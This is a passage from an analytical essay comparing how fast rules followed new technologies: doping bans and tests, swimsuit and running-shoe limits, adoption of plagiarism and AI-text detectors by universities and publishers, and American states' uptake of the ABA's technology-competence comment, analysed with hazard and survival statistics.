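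The list alone does not explain the speed, however. The commission had a list from 1968 but did not add steroids until the mid-1970s, although they were well known in the sport. The later bans came quickly mainly because the commission had stopped requiring a test for a drug before banning it. The record also makes some bans look quicker than they were. Athletes hide doping, so the "first known use" is often the year somebody exposed it, and a lag counted from that year is shorter than one counted from the actual first use. The meldonium ban looks fast if counted from the monitoring programme, but the drug had been on sale in eastern Europe for decades. The table also includes only famous drugs that were eventually banned.

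A standing list did far less for enforcement, because a committee can add an entry at one meeting whether or not any laboratory is close to a test. Tests came 19 years after the ban for transfusions, 15 for growth hormone and 10 for EPO. The waits got shorter, but they depended on chemistry and money. Catlin and colleagues say there was no permanent international fund for anti-doping research until WADA began. WADA had allocated $31.4 million to research projects by the end of 2007.

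### Wording that covers drugs nobody has invented yet

Most of the list consists of classes of substance, each with examples and a phrase that extends the ban to similar ones. The 1968 list has "similar substances" after several of its examples, and from the 1970s the usual phrase was "and related compounds". Donike explained in 1979 that the phrase was strictly unnecessary, because the ban already applied to the whole class. Its purpose was to make clear that the ban covered drugs not listed by name, including those newly synthesised or only just on the market. He thought it also applied to medicines that the body converts into a banned substance.

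The best-known test of the wording came in 2003. Chemists working with a Californian company, the Bay Area Laboratory Co-operative, had supplied athletes with tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid that standard tests did not detect. A coach sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a used syringe containing a sample. The chemist Don Catlin identified the drug and built a test for it the same year, according to Anti-Doping Research's *Anti-Doping Timeline*. Sports bodies did not need a new ban because THG was plainly related to the listed steroids, so the case against an athlete depended only on proof of use.

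Banning "similar substances" covers variants of known drugs but not new kinds of doping. The 1968 classes could not have covered steroids under any reading of that phrase. Transfusions are not a drug, so the commission had to add a separate category for methods. The IOC Medical Commission's *1989 List of Prohibited Classes of Substances and Prohibited Methods* (1989) has a class called "peptide hormones and analogues". By 1994 the heading also mentioned glycoprotein hormones, the chemical family that includes EPO.

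WADA has broadened its power to ban drugs in two ways. It can list a substance that meets two of three criteria: it can enhance performance, it can endanger health, or its use is against the spirit of sport. The agency can therefore ban a drug without spending years on research to show that it works. Fitch notes that a controlled trial confirmed the strength gains from high doses of testosterone only in 1996, two decades after the steroid ban. Since 2011 the list has also barred any drug that no government health authority has approved for human treatment, whatever its chemistry, which comes close to banning new drugs in advance.

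Broad wording leaves athletes uncertain about what is banned and leads to arguments at hearings. Pihkala's 1928 complaint still applies to any rule that depends on what is "similar". Sports bodies reduce the problem by adding long lists of examples and letting athletes apply for an exemption when they need a banned medicine.

### Why a working test was not enough

By 1974 steroids were banned and there was a test for them, but athletes went on using them for years with little risk. The drugs take effect during training, and the tests took place at competitions, so users stopped in time to pass. Jenő Kamuti, a Hungarian doctor and former fencer, estimated that athletes at the 1980 Games had stopped two or three months beforehand. East German scientists gave their athletes testosterone injections in the final weeks, because the tests of the time could not distinguish injected testosterone from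 the body's own.

The 1980 Moscow Games produced no positive results, and de Merode called them the purest ever. Donike then privately examined some of the leftover samples with a new method that compared testosterone with epitestosterone, a related substance that the body normally produces in roughly equal amounts. Hunt (2008), in *The Lessons of Crisis*, reports that a fifth of the samples Donike examined, including those of sixteen gold medallists, were above the limit the IOC later adopted. Fitch cites a lower figure from a doctoral thesis, 7.1 per cent of the women's samples. The two figures are not directly comparable, but both contradict the official result.

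The head of East Germany's doping laboratory worked out how to defeat the new method within a year, by giving athletes epitestosterone to restore the ratio. He was a member of the IOC's Medical Commission at the time.

It took much longer to start testing athletes in training than to develop the test. In 1987 the athletics federation's medical commission announced a plan for year-round random testing, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Track and Field Group Will Conduct Year-Round Drug Tests*. Opponents had called unannounced visits an intrusion into athletes' private lives. Catlin and colleagues date the federation's out-of-competition tests to 1991 and call it the first international sports body to introduce them. By that date, testing at times when athletes were likely to be taking steroids began seventeen years after the first steroid test.

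Some officials did not want to find doping. The Los Angeles organisers said in 1983 that they would not test for testosterone or caffeine unless the IOC proved that the science was sound. After the 1984 Games, the American Olympic committee admitted that 86 of its athletes had tested positive beforehand, ten of them at the official trials. Across all the Olympics from 1968 to 1998, only 53 athletes tested positive. Organisational theorists call such a gap between formal rules and practice "decoupling".

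Police and governments forced the next change. Shortly before the 1998 Tour de France began, the French authorities found large quantities of EPO, steroids and amphetamines in the car of a physiotherapist with the Festina cycling team, and during the race they raided the team's hotels and cars. The public wanted to know why the police had found what sport's own inspectors had not. The IOC called a world conference in Lausanne in February 1999, where government ministers insisted on an independent agency. WADA was founded on 10 November, little more than a year after the scandal. Its World Anti-Doping Code, which set common rules, took effect in January 2004, about five and a half years after the scandal.

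The Code changed what counted as a breach, so officials could punish some cheats without a positive test. Under the version Catlin and colleagues describe, doping offences included refusing a test, tampering with a sample, possessing a banned drug and being absent from the location given to testers. Signing the Code is voluntary in principle, but a federation that refuses cannot take part in the Olympics. Positive tests at the Summer Games rose from 2 in 1996 to 11 in 2000 and 23 in 2004. The IOC presented a later fall as progress, until the exposure of state-run doping in Russia from 2014 onwards showed how much testers had missed. Revised versions of the Code came into force in 2009, 2015 and 2021.

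### Swimsuits and running shoes

Equipment rules are a useful comparison because officials can usually see or measure a breach. Speedo launched its LZR Racer swimsuit in February 2008. Its polyurethane panels compressed the body and reduced drag. The swimming federation, then known as FINA, had approved the suit, and swimmers wearing it dominated the Beijing Olympics that August. Rival firms responded with suits made entirely of polyurethane, which also helped swimmers float.

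FINA first tried to limit the suits, adopting rules in Dubai in March 2009 on how thick and buoyant they could be and how much of the body they could cover, but swimmers kept breaking records. On 24 July 2009 its congress in Rome voted overwhelmingly to go back to textile suits. The ban did not take effect until 1 January 2010, so the world championships that followed the vote still produced 43 world records. Men's suits now run from the waist to the knee and women's from the shoulders to the knee. The vote came seventeen months after the launch, and the ban took effect a little over five months later.

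Athletics took longer to regulate running shoes. Runners wore prototypes of Nike's Vaporfly, with a carbon-fibre plate in a thick, springy sole, at the 2016 Olympics, and the shoe went on sale in 2017. The sport already had a rule against shoes that gave an unfair advantage, but it set no measurements. In October 2019 Eliud Kipchoge ran the marathon distance in under two hours in a newer prototype, and Brigid Kosgei broke the women's marathon record the next day in Vaporflys. On 31 January 2020 the federation banned road shoes with soles thicker than 40 millimetres or more than one rigid plate. From 30 April, runners could compete only in models that had been on open sale for at least four months.

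FINA banned the new technology from swimming, while the athletics federation allowed most of it and set a limit just above the shoes already on the market. By then, two and a half years after the shoes' commercial release, many competitors owned a pair. That delay probably made an outright ban harder, although the shoes' supporters also had a reasonable case that better footwear was an ordinary improvement.

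Equipment rules did not arrive noticeably faster than the later doping bans. The swimsuit vote came after seventeen months, longer than the delay over blood doping, and the shoe limits took longer than most estimates for EPO. But once the equipment rules passed, neither federation had to wait for a laboratory test to enforce them. An official can check the cut of a suit at the poolside, and a referee can compare a shoe model with a list of approved shoes, even though the carbon plate is hidden inside the sole. A rule against undisclosed use of AI is more like the EPO ban than the swimsuit ban wherever the finished work carries no reliable trace of how someone made it, and AI-text detection software only partly solves this problem.

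## Adopting a tool without a rule: plagiarism-detection software

Universities already forbade plagiarism when a company offered them software to detect copied essays, and many bought it before deciding what to do with its results. Sports bodies, by contrast, banned EPO ten years before they could test for it.

"Adoption" can mean three things. A university can buy a tool, which lets staff use it, require staff or students to use it, or make rules about its output, such as whether a high score is enough to accuse a student. Only the last two involve rules, so a survey that counts licences does not show when universities began to require the software or to limit what staff did with its results.

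### What text-matching software does

Text-matching software compares a submitted document with a large database and highlights overlapping passages. The Brown Daily Herald's *Plagiarism detection service Turnitin spreads to over 4,000 schools worldwide* (2005) reports that Turnitin, the best-known product, marked any run of more than eight consecutive words that a paper shared with another source and sent the instructor a report. Its database held 4.5 billion pages, and each new student paper became part of it.

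The software finds matching text, which is not the same as plagiarism. As Anson and Kruse explain in *Plagiarism Detection and Intertextuality Software* (2023), the similarity score includes correctly cited quotations as well as plagiarized ones. The software also flags common phrases and the long names of institutions, and it misses much translated material. John Barrie, Turnitin's chief executive, argued in 2005 that there was no risk of a false accusation because the professor made the decision. That is true only if the professor reads the matches instead of just looking at the percentage, which the software cannot ensure.

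### How Turnitin spread

Barrie and other doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, designed the program in 1996, and the company counts its history from about 1998. By September 2001 more than 100 universities and thousands of high schools subscribed, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Web site designed to catch Internet plagiarism* (2001). The Brown student paper reported 4,000 institutions in 2005. In *Globalizing Plagiarism and Writing Assessment* (2024), Canzonetta and Kannan record the company's claims of more than 10,000 institutions in 2015 and 15,000 in 2016. These counts probably all come from the company and mix schools with universities, so they show fast growth but not what share of universities had the software.

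Britain has better figures because one public body offered the software to everyone. The Joint Information Systems Committee (Jisc), which supports computing in British universities, set up a plagiarism advisory service in September 2002. Jisc made Turnitin free to universities and colleges, according to Rowell's *Addressing student plagiarism in the UK, 10 years on* (2013). *Is it cheating or learning the craft of writing?* (Graham-Matheson and Starr, 2013) reports that more than 95 per cent of British institutions used it by 2009, within seven years of the free offer. Rowell put the figure at 98 per cent in 2013. Both figures come from people who worked for Turnitin, but they are probably not far off.

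American universities bought the software even though they had to pay for it and many of their writing specialists disliked it. A 2010 survey of 523 American institutions, cited in *Turnitin*, a critical web text about the company, found that the share of public universities with campus licences for detection services had risen from about 60 per cent in 2008 to nearly 80 per cent.

This growth did not come from evidence that the software deterred cheating. When Barrie tried the program on students at Berkeley, he caught one in three plagiarising even though he had told them about the program. In a later experiment that Anson and Kruse describe, instructors warned half the students in two sections of a psychology course that Turnitin would check their papers, and those students plagiarised as much as the rest.

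### The universities that declined

Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Stanford did not use Turnitin in 2005. The Stanford Review's *Stanford plagarism and Turnitin.com* reports that Stanford and Princeton did not use it because officials thought that having a private website check for plagiarism would violate the spirit of their honour codes and infringe students' copyright. Harvard began a pilot in 2006. The Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), the main American association of college writing teachers, called Harvard the first Ivy League university to announce that it would adopt the service, although the Brown paper had already listed Dartmouth, also in the Ivy League, as a licence holder.

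In Canada, students as well as administrators opposed Turnitin. The Coast, a Halifax weekly, reported that two student union leaders at Mount Saint Vincent University campaigned against it for most of a school year. In March 2006 they persuaded the university's senate to ban it until at least 2009. Dalhousie University, also in Halifax, let its contract lapse in 2011. CAUT Bulletin's *Dalhousie opts out of Turnitin.com* (2011) reports that the university's chief information officer worried that American law enforcement agencies could demand student records from the company.

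Unlike a purchase, these refusals are binding rules, because they determine what every instructor may do. They are rare, and histories that count only licences omit them.

### Owning the software and using it

Canterbury Christ Church University in England still let programme directors choose whether to use Turnitin in 2010 and 2011, at least eight years after Jisc's free offer. Graham-Matheson and Starr, who studied the university in those years, found that about 40 programmes used it, covering some 5,000 of 18,000 students. They recommended making it compulsory where possible, and the university's managers agreed.

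Other universities had the same gap. The University of Minnesota had a contract from 2001, but The Minnesota Daily's *Policing plagiarism in a digital age* reports that only 317 instructors had registered by the 2006–07 academic year. *Barriers to Faculty Adoption of Plagiarism Detection Software at a Canadian University* (Sim, 2021) found that many staff did not use the software available to them, citing a lack of training, procedures that discouraged them from reporting cases, and doubts about students' privacy and copyright.

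Slovakia went furthest towards a formal rule. An October 2009 amendment to its higher education law required every university under Slovak law to use a national checking system, while British universities were still adopting such checks one by one.

Rules on using the software came slowly and unevenly. In March 2004 the senate of McGill University in Montreal debated a policy on detection software that the university had already tried out, and sent it back to a committee. McGill Reporter's *Senate report* (2004) says several dozen students came with placards. McMaster University, in Ontario, approved Turnitin, but its *McMaster Turnitin Guidelines* barred instructors from making it mandatory and required them to tell students they were using it. Canterbury Christ Church required staff who used the software to check every student taking an assignment, not only those they suspected. Rowell's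 list of what had changed in Britain after ten years includes guidance on how and when to use Turnitin as one of the achievements.

The tool may also have led to rules that would not otherwise have existed. Rowell says that many British institutions wrote their first academic integrity policies. As an adviser employed by the vendor, Rowell had reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because a university whose software flags many suspicious cases has to decide how to handle them.

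### What the writing teachers said

The professional bodies closest to the problem objected early, with little effect. The Council of Writing Program Administrators, whose members direct college writing programmes in the United States, published *Defining and Avoiding Plagiarism* in January 2003, about five years after the company started. The document advised teachers to use detection services "cautiously", because they were not always reliable and were no substitute for responsible teaching.

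The CCCC's intellectual property caucus warned that the software could turn teachers into police and treat students as suspects. Canzonetta and Kannan date the group's opposition to 2006. The full association acted in 2013, when members at a business meeting passed a motion stating that it did not endorse detection services. In the same motion, they asked institutions that used these services to notify students at the start of term, offer an easy way to opt out and let students check drafts before submitting the final version.

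Both statements are guidance. Neither body could discipline a teacher who ignored its advice or control what universities bought. By 2013, fifteen years after the company started, most large universities had the software. Canzonetta and Kannan, who share the associations' objections, concede that repeated criticism had not affected Turnitin's spread.

The courts did not stop schools from using the software either. In 2007 four students sued Turnitin's owner, iParadigms, for storing their papers. Kim Gainer of Radford University recounts that a judge ruled against them in 2008, partly because they had clicked "I agree" when uploading their work. An appeals court upheld the main parts of the decision in 2009. The students' schools had required them to use the site, so they could hardly refuse the terms the vendor had written for their papers.

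### CrossCheck in scholarly publishing

Journals began checking manuscripts for plagiarism later than universities began checking students' work. In August 2007 Crossref, an association of scholarly publishers, announced that six of its members would test a system built on iParadigms' software (Crossref, 2007). By May 2008 eight publishers had taken part in the pilot, according to Gill's *Journals test software to catch cheats* (2008). The service, called CrossCheck, opened to all members on 19 June 2008, and the American Psychological Association became its 50th participant in April 2009 (Crossref, *CrossCheck Plagiarism Screening Service Adds 50th Publisher*, 2009).

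CrossCheck needed many publishers to join quickly because most published articles were behind paywalls, and no program could compare a manuscript with them until the publishers supplied the text. Crossref required subscribers to share their articles with a common database. By 2010, when large publishers were preparing to extend CrossCheck across their journals, 83 publishers had joined and the database held 25.5 million articles, according to Butler's *Journals step up plagiarism policing*. Those 83 were under 3 per cent of Crossref's 3,108 members but included most of the largest.

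The pilots produced some alarming numbers, but rates differed too much between journals for any single one to describe publishing as a whole. Taylor & Francis tested three science journals for six months and rejected 21 of 216 submissions at one, 6 per cent at another and 13 of 56 at the third. Headlines favoured the last figure, 23 per cent, which rests on just 13 rejected papers. The publisher had deliberately picked journals with a history of plagiarism, and its own manager expected much lower rates elsewhere. The BMJ Group, a medical publisher, screened hundreds of articles at four journals and found only one possible case. Another publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, rejected 7 per cent of accepted articles at one journal.

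Publishers, like universities, bought the service without requiring its use. Elsevier left the decision to each journal's editor-in-chief, and most editors checked only papers that already looked suspicious. In 2010 all participating publishers together checked about 8,000 articles a month, or fewer than 100,000 a year, while Elsevier's journals alone had received 500,000 submissions in 2008. Fees started at 75 cents an article, but someone had to read every match, so the obstacle was editors' time rather than price.

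### Checking images without a vendor

Image screening in scientific journals started with a rule. In 2002 the Journal of Cell Biology began examining the figures in every accepted paper. Its editors wrote a standard on which digital adjustments authors could make, and staff looked for breaches by eye, using ordinary image software to reveal erased backgrounds and pasted edges. The journal had both a rule and a routine check twelve years before World Press Photo started comparing entries with camera files.

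Few journals quickly copied the image-screening rule. There was no product to buy, so each journal that wanted to screen images had to train people and pay for their time. The Science family of journals did not adopt automated image checks across all its titles until January 2024, when several companies already sold the software. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a good rule can spread more slowly than a mediocre tool if no company sells a product for applying the rule.

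### AI-text detectors since 2023

ChatGPT let students hand in text that they had not written and that matched no source. Turnitin responded on 4 April 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, with a detector that estimates how much of a document an AI system wrote. Turnitin (2023) announced that more than 10,700 institutions would get it in the products they already used, with no extra steps. By 30 June, nearly 98 per cent of its institutions had the feature enabled in at least one account, according to EdTech Chronicle's *Turnitin AI Detection Feature Reviews More Than 65 Million Papers*.

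That is faster than any rule in the record so far, but it is a poor measure of how quickly universities decide, because most got the detector without doing anything. Those that did not want it had to opt out. Honi Soit, a Sydney student newspaper, reported that, according to the company, about 2 per cent of customers had done so at launch. If the figure refers to the 10,700 institutions, a little over 200 opted out.

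Some universities complained about the lack of time. The day after the launch, the University of Manchester told students in *Use of AI (Artificial Intelligence) detection tools in Turnitin* (2023) that Turnitin had not explained its accuracy figures satisfactorily or given the university a chance to test the tool. Colorado State University, in *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*, objected to having to work to Turnitin's timetable. In Britain, UCISA, a membership body for university technology staff, negotiated a temporary right to opt out, which Cambridge and others used, according to Techzine, a technology news site.

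Other universities switched the detector off after trying it. Vanderbilt, in Tennessee, did so in August 2023. According to Edugist, it calculated that a 1 per cent error rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. Oregon State followed in September 2023. The University of Cape Town did the same in October 2025, according to ITWeb, and Washington State University in February 2026.

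Washington State's reasons are the best documented. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, estimated that a 1 per cent error rate meant almost 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 pieces of work the university checked in one term. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the hearing cases about AI use ended without a finding against the student because the accuser had offered only the detector's result, a practice the university already prohibited. The university's faculty senate replied in *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) that the cancellation punished careful instructors, who used the score as a reason to look further, for the conduct of those who broke the rule. It also asked why nobody had consulted it.

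The senate had a point, but the careful instructors had a harder job with AI detection than with text matching. Someone who doubts a similarity report can open the source and compare the passages, whereas an AI score comes with no source to check. A small error rate can also make a large share of the flags false. Turnitin flagged 10.3 per cent of the first 65 million papers as more than a fifth AI-written. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of papers at that threshold, about one flag in ten is false, and an instructor cannot tell which from the score.

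Nobody has a reliable count of universities that restrict detectors. In July 2026, *Півсотні університетів заборонили у себе детектори штучного інтелекту* (2026), from the Ukrainian state institute UkrINTEI, drew attention to an unofficial list of about fifty that had banned or limited them. The true number is almost certainly higher, given the opt-outs at launch. Publishers wrote rules on AI authorship and disclosure in the same period, but those rules apply to authors, not to the use of detector scores.

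### Why vendors matter

Tools spread faster than rules in all of these cases except image screening. Almost all British universities adopted text matching within seven years, but the rules on using it were still uneven after ten. Turnitin's AI detector reached most of the company's customers within three months, and some universities took nearly three years to decide against using it.

Vendors account for much of the difference. A company has a sales staff and a reason to approach every institution, whereas a professional association publishes a statement and relies on members to read it. Turnitin could also add its AI detector to a product that universities already had, so they got it by default unless they objected, with no new purchase to approve. It timed the release in response to competitors and to customers' alarm about ChatGPT, and a university senate that meets a few times a year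 could not have debated the detector properly before it appeared.

Vendors can also provoke rules. In 2026 Turnitin proposed new licence terms that, according to the University of Southampton, would have let it train AI services on student work. Turnitin denied that it was using student work to train its writing tool. Southampton decided not to renew its contract beyond the 2026–27 academic year (Times Higher Education, *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*, 2026). In November University College London announced that it would phase out Turnitin's marking product during the same academic year (Times Higher Education, *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns*, 2026). Writing teachers had been raising the ownership of student papers for about twenty years, but the proposed terms led these universities to act on it within months.

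Reilly (2026), in *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism*, reports that Turnitin has told Queen's University in Ontario that it will not change its terms before 1 September 2027. Universities that still use Turnitin at that point may have 30 days' notice to decide whether it can train AI on their students' essays.

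## From the first adopter to the whole profession: technology competence for American lawyers

Changes to the ethics rules for American lawyers spread through deliberate decisions by individual states, whereas most universities got Turnitin's AI detector without deciding anything. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association, writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, but they don't bind lawyers until a state adopts them, usually by order of its highest court. A state can also rewrite the ABA's text, reject it or ignore it.

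In August 2012 the ABA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, amended an official comment on Model Rule 1.1, the rule that requires lawyers to be competent. The comment already told lawyers to keep up with changes in the law and its practice, and the House added that this includes "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Robert Ambrogi, a journalist who covers legal technology, called the vote a sea change and began to list the states that followed it. The current version, LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, gives a date for nearly every one. Few records of how a rule spreads are as clear, because fifty comparable bodies could adopt the same wording from the same day.

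Under the preamble to the Model Rules, comments explain the rules but add no obligations, so the technology comment falls somewhere between guidance and a binding rule. A lawyer who mishandles client data because they don't understand the software breaches Rule 1.1 rather than the comment, but the comment makes it hard to argue that competence concerns only the law.

Puerto Rico went further than the comment. Its new code has a specific rule on technology competence, which took effect in January 2026, according to LawNext's *Puerto Rico Adopts Duty of Technology Competence* (2025).

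Counting from the August 2012 vote measures only how long the rule took to spread. Lawyers had been using email and electronic documents for years by then, so the full lag from the technology to the rule is longer.

### Counting the states

Delaware adopted the comment first, in January 2013, five months after the vote. Three more states followed that year, and the list shows 39 dated adoptions by the end of 2021. The list includes Montana without a date, so the table covers the other 49 states. The row for 2026 adds Rhode Island, whose order came after the latest version of the list.

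| Year | States without the comment at the start | Adopted during the year | Hazard rate | Share still without it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 49 | 4 | 8% | 92% |
| 2014 | 45 | 6 | 13% | 80% |
| 2015 | 39 | 11 | 28% | 57% |
| 2016 | 28 | 5 | 18% | 47% |
| 2017 | 23 | 6 | 26% | 35% |
| 2018 | 17 | 2 | 12% | 31% |
| 2019 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 24% |
| 2020 | 12 | 0 | 0% | 24% |
| 2021 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 20% |
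| 2022 to 2025 | 10 | 0 | 0% in each year | 20% |
| 2026, to June | 10 | 1 | 10% | 18% |

Most of these are approval dates, and changes often take effect some time after a court approves them. By effective date, 17 states had the comment at the end of 2015, rather than 21. The list gives only an effective date for Arizona, 1 January 2015, so the court there probably approved the change in 2014.

It is also not always obvious which decision to count. The New York entry records a vote of the state bar association. Virginia's bar council voted for the change in February 2015, but the change had no effect until the state supreme court approved it that December. The highest court in Massachusetts announced that it would adopt the comment, but delayed the formal order until it had dealt with other proposals in the same package, some of which needed oral argument.

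None of this changes the general picture, but it can shift a single state's date by most of a year. Counting states also gives Wyoming the same weight as California, which adopted the comment only in 2021. Measuring the share of American lawyers whose rules included the comment would require weighting each state by its number of lawyers.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

The hazard rate for a year is the number of states that adopted the comment that year divided by the number that could still adopt it at the start of the year. In 2015, 11 of the remaining 39 states adopted it, a hazard rate of 28 per cent. Dividing by all 49 would give 22 per cent, which is too low because ten had already adopted it.

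A survival curve plots the share of bodies that have not yet adopted a rule against the time since the clock started. (The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually a death.) To calculate it, multiply together the chances of getting through each year without adopting. For the end of 2014 that is

(1 − 4/49) × (1 − 6/45) = 39/49, or about 80 per cent.

Here the product equals the share of states that have not yet adopted the rule, so the multiplication isn't needed, but it becomes necessary when the observer loses track of some bodies, for example because two associations merge or a survey stops covering one. Such a body counts in the denominator until the observer loses track of it, so no one has to guess what it did next. Statisticians call the result the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

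The median lag, the point at which the curve falls to one half, is four years and one month, or four years and five months by effective date. Montana's missing date could move either figure by only a few weeks. Oklahoma was the 25th of the 49 states to adopt, on 19 September 2016. When Florida adopted ten days later, more than half of all fifty states had the comment, which puts the profession on the fourth rung of the ladder.

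States did not adopt the comment quickly, given that it cost nothing and banned nothing. Seven years after the ABA vote, 35 states had adopted it, or 36 if Montana had acted by then. Text-matching software reached almost every British university in the same amount of time.

For the ten states that had not adopted by the end of 2025, we know only that the lag is more than thirteen years. Leaving them out lowers the median lag from four years and one month to three years and four months.

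The error is larger when the data are collected early, and forecasters nearly always have to use early data. At the end of 2015, 28 of the 49 states had not adopted the comment, so the median lag for all 49 could not yet be known, except that it must be more than three years and four months. The 21 states that had adopted it had a median lag of two years and five months. A report giving only that figure would have been accurate, but readers would naturally have concluded that the other states were about to follow. Early evidence on any new rule has the same defect, because the first adopters are by definition the quick ones.

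### Why a single rate fails

In the simplest model of diffusion, every state that has not yet adopted has the same chance of doing so each year. The estimate of that chance is the number of adoptions divided by the number of state-years at risk, where a state-year is one state waiting for one year. From 2013 to 2021 there were 39 adoptions in 240 state-years, a rate of 16.25 per cent. Including the last five months of 2012, when no state acted, would lower it to 15 per cent.

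If a state has a 16.25 per cent chance of adopting the comment each year, its chance of not adopting in four years is (1 − 0.1625)⁴, or 0.49. The model predicts that about five of the ten states left at the start of 2022 would adopt by the end of 2025, but none did. If the states decided independently, the chance that none would adopt was 0.49¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

Adoptions had slowed by then, so a fairer test might use only the later years. From 2018 to 2021 there were 7 adoptions in 56 state-years, or 12.5 per cent a year. At that rate, we would expect four adoptions in the next four years, and the chance of none is about one in two hundred.

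Gaps in the list could account for some of the shortfall. Ambrogi relies partly on readers to report changes, and dated updates in an older version at LawNext show that some were added months late. Utah adopted the comment in March 2015 but was not listed until December, and Indiana adopted it in July 2017 but was not listed until the following March. An adoption from late 2025 could well be missing, but delays of that length cannot explain four years without an adoption, and the list did add the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico in 2025. The calculation's assumption that courts act independently is a bigger weakness. If courts watch one another, they may all hold off at the same time, which would make several years without an adoption less surprising than the calculation suggests.

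The more likely explanation is that the states differed from the start in how willing they were to adopt. Suppose forty states each have a 25 per cent chance of adopting each year and ten have a 2 per cent chance. In the first year the average chance is about 20 per cent. After nine years, about three of the forty and eight of the ten have yet to adopt, and the average chance among them is about 8 per cent. The average falls because most of the willing states have already adopted, even though no state has become more reluctant.

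The hazard rose from 8 per cent in 2013 to 28 per cent in 2015, whereas this sorting alone would have made it fall from the start. Courts need time to refer a proposal to a committee, invite comments and issue an order, so even a willing state could hardly have acted in the first few months. The result is a slow start, a few busy years and a long tail of late adoptions. A model with a constant rate matches the overall average but misses all three features.

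### What to expect from the states that wait

For a forecaster, the useful figure is the chance that a state will act soon given how long it has already waited. It fell steadily:

- Of the 39 states without the comment at the end of 2014, 22 adopted it within three years (56 per cent).
- Of the 17 without it at the end of 2017, 5 did (29 per cent).
- Of the 12 without it at the end of 2020, 2 did (17 per cent).

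A state that has waited nine years is therefore not overdue, because adoption has no schedule. In the older version of his list, Ambrogi wrote that adoption in the remaining states was "only a matter of time". That may prove true of all of them, but he gave no date, and a lawyer in one of the ten who expected adoption within a year or two would have been wrong for a decade.

The four years without an adoption also set a rough upper limit on the adoption rate among the last states. At 7 per cent a year, forty state-years would pass without an adoption about one time in twenty, so a much higher rate is implausible. Counting Rhode Island, there was one adoption in about fifty state-years, a rate of 2 per cent a year. If nothing changes, rates of 2 to 7 per cent would mean roughly one or two more adoptions among the remaining nine states by the end of 2030, though this estimate rests on a single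 adoption.

Among the latest adopters, Puerto Rico took up technology competence when its Supreme Court replaced a code of ethics that had been in force since 1970, while Rhode Island acted because of AI. Rhode Island's chief justice set up a committee on AI and the courts under a 2024 order, and the Rhode Island Supreme Court's *Executive Order No. 2025-06* (2025) continued the committee's work and required a progress report by 27 February 2026. The court adopted the technology amendment on 17 June in *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (2026). The amendment uses the ABA's sentence but replaces "relevant technology" with "existing and developing technology". The same order adopted advisory interim guidelines on generative AI for lawyers and judges.

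Rhode Island acted thirteen years and ten months after the ABA vote, about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT and roughly two years after the committee was created. The first figure correctly measures diffusion but is misleading about the court, which was responding to a new technology shock and used the ABA's wording because it was already available. On that reading, none of the last ten states adopted the comment for its original reasons after 2021. Forecasters should look for events that reopen a late state's rules, such as a general revision of the code or a new committee, and give much less weight to how many neighbouring states have already adopted the comment.

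It is unclear why the other nine have not adopted the sentence. Some may think the ordinary duty of competence already covers technology. Others may have no convenient place for it. Montana, for example, put its version in the preamble to its rules.

### From advice to rule text

Several states advised lawyers on technology before they adopted the comment. The New Hampshire Bar Association told lawyers in an advisory opinion on cloud computing (2012-13/4) that they needed a basic understanding of the technologies they used. The state adopted the comment in November 2015. A 2015 ethics opinion from the State Bar of California cited the ABA's comment and required lawyers in litigation to be competent in handling electronic evidence or to work with someone who was. California adopted the comment in February 2021, more than five years later. Lawyers in both states had notice of the duty well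 before the dates in the table.

The ABA also gives advice before it amends the Model Rules or their comments. Its ethics committee publishes formal opinions on how the rules apply to particular problems. These opinions don't need a vote of the House of Delegates, but changes to a rule or comment do. In 2026 the committee and other ABA bodies proposed a package of amendments to the comments, most of which would move the substance of old opinions into the official text. The resolutions, which draw on eight opinions, appear in the papers for a July meeting of Colorado's rules committee (Colorado Judicial Branch, 2026).

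| Opinion | Subject | Years until the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence | 17 |
| 2011 | Changing the fee during a case | 15 |
| 2015 | Contacting someone whose lawyer handles only part of the case | 11 |
| 2016 | Referral fees where a lawyer has a conflict of interest | 10 |
| 2017 | When information about a former client is "generally known" | 9 |
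| 2018 | Telling a client about a serious mistake | 8 |
| 2021 | Replying to criticism online | 5 |
| 2022 | Lawyers who represent themselves | 4 |

The median is nine and a half years, more than twice as long as the median state took to adopt the technology comment. The House voted on at least part of the package on 3 August 2026. Law360's *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment* reports that on the first day of the meeting the House clarified the rules on client confidentiality and on prosecutors' responsibilities. The seventeen-year case therefore ended in adoption, and the five-year one almost certainly did too, since the comment on online criticism belongs to the confidentiality rule. For the amendments on fees, mistakes and contact with represented people, it is safest to read the table's figures as the time from an opinion to a formal proposal. If the House did not pass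 them, those opinions are censored cases, and their lags are longer than the table shows.

Disagreement does not explain the wait, since every resolution in the package lists "None" under its heading for minority views and opposition, inside or outside the ABA. The House can also pass much more divisive changes. It voted 216 to 102 for an amendment on when lawyers must withdraw from a case, after what one delegate called a spirited debate, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *ABA resolution strenghtens requirement for attorney vigilance*.

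Urgency is a better explanation. Once a committee has published an opinion, lawyers can read its view there, so adding the same point to a comment can wait until someone has time to prepare a batch. In February 2026 the ABA adopted a new rule on clients who have difficulty making decisions, which left outdated wording in three comments elsewhere. The same package includes a resolution to fix this visible inconsistency, which the committees had ready for the August meeting, six months later. Under the same procedure, they took up to seventeen years to write a settled interpretation into a comment.

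All eight cases end in the same month because the committee submitted them together. The nine-and-a-half-year median therefore measures how old the opinions were when the committee dealt with part of its backlog, not how long an ABA opinion usually takes to become a comment. The sample also omits opinions that never became comments, the same selection bias as with the failed photography icon.

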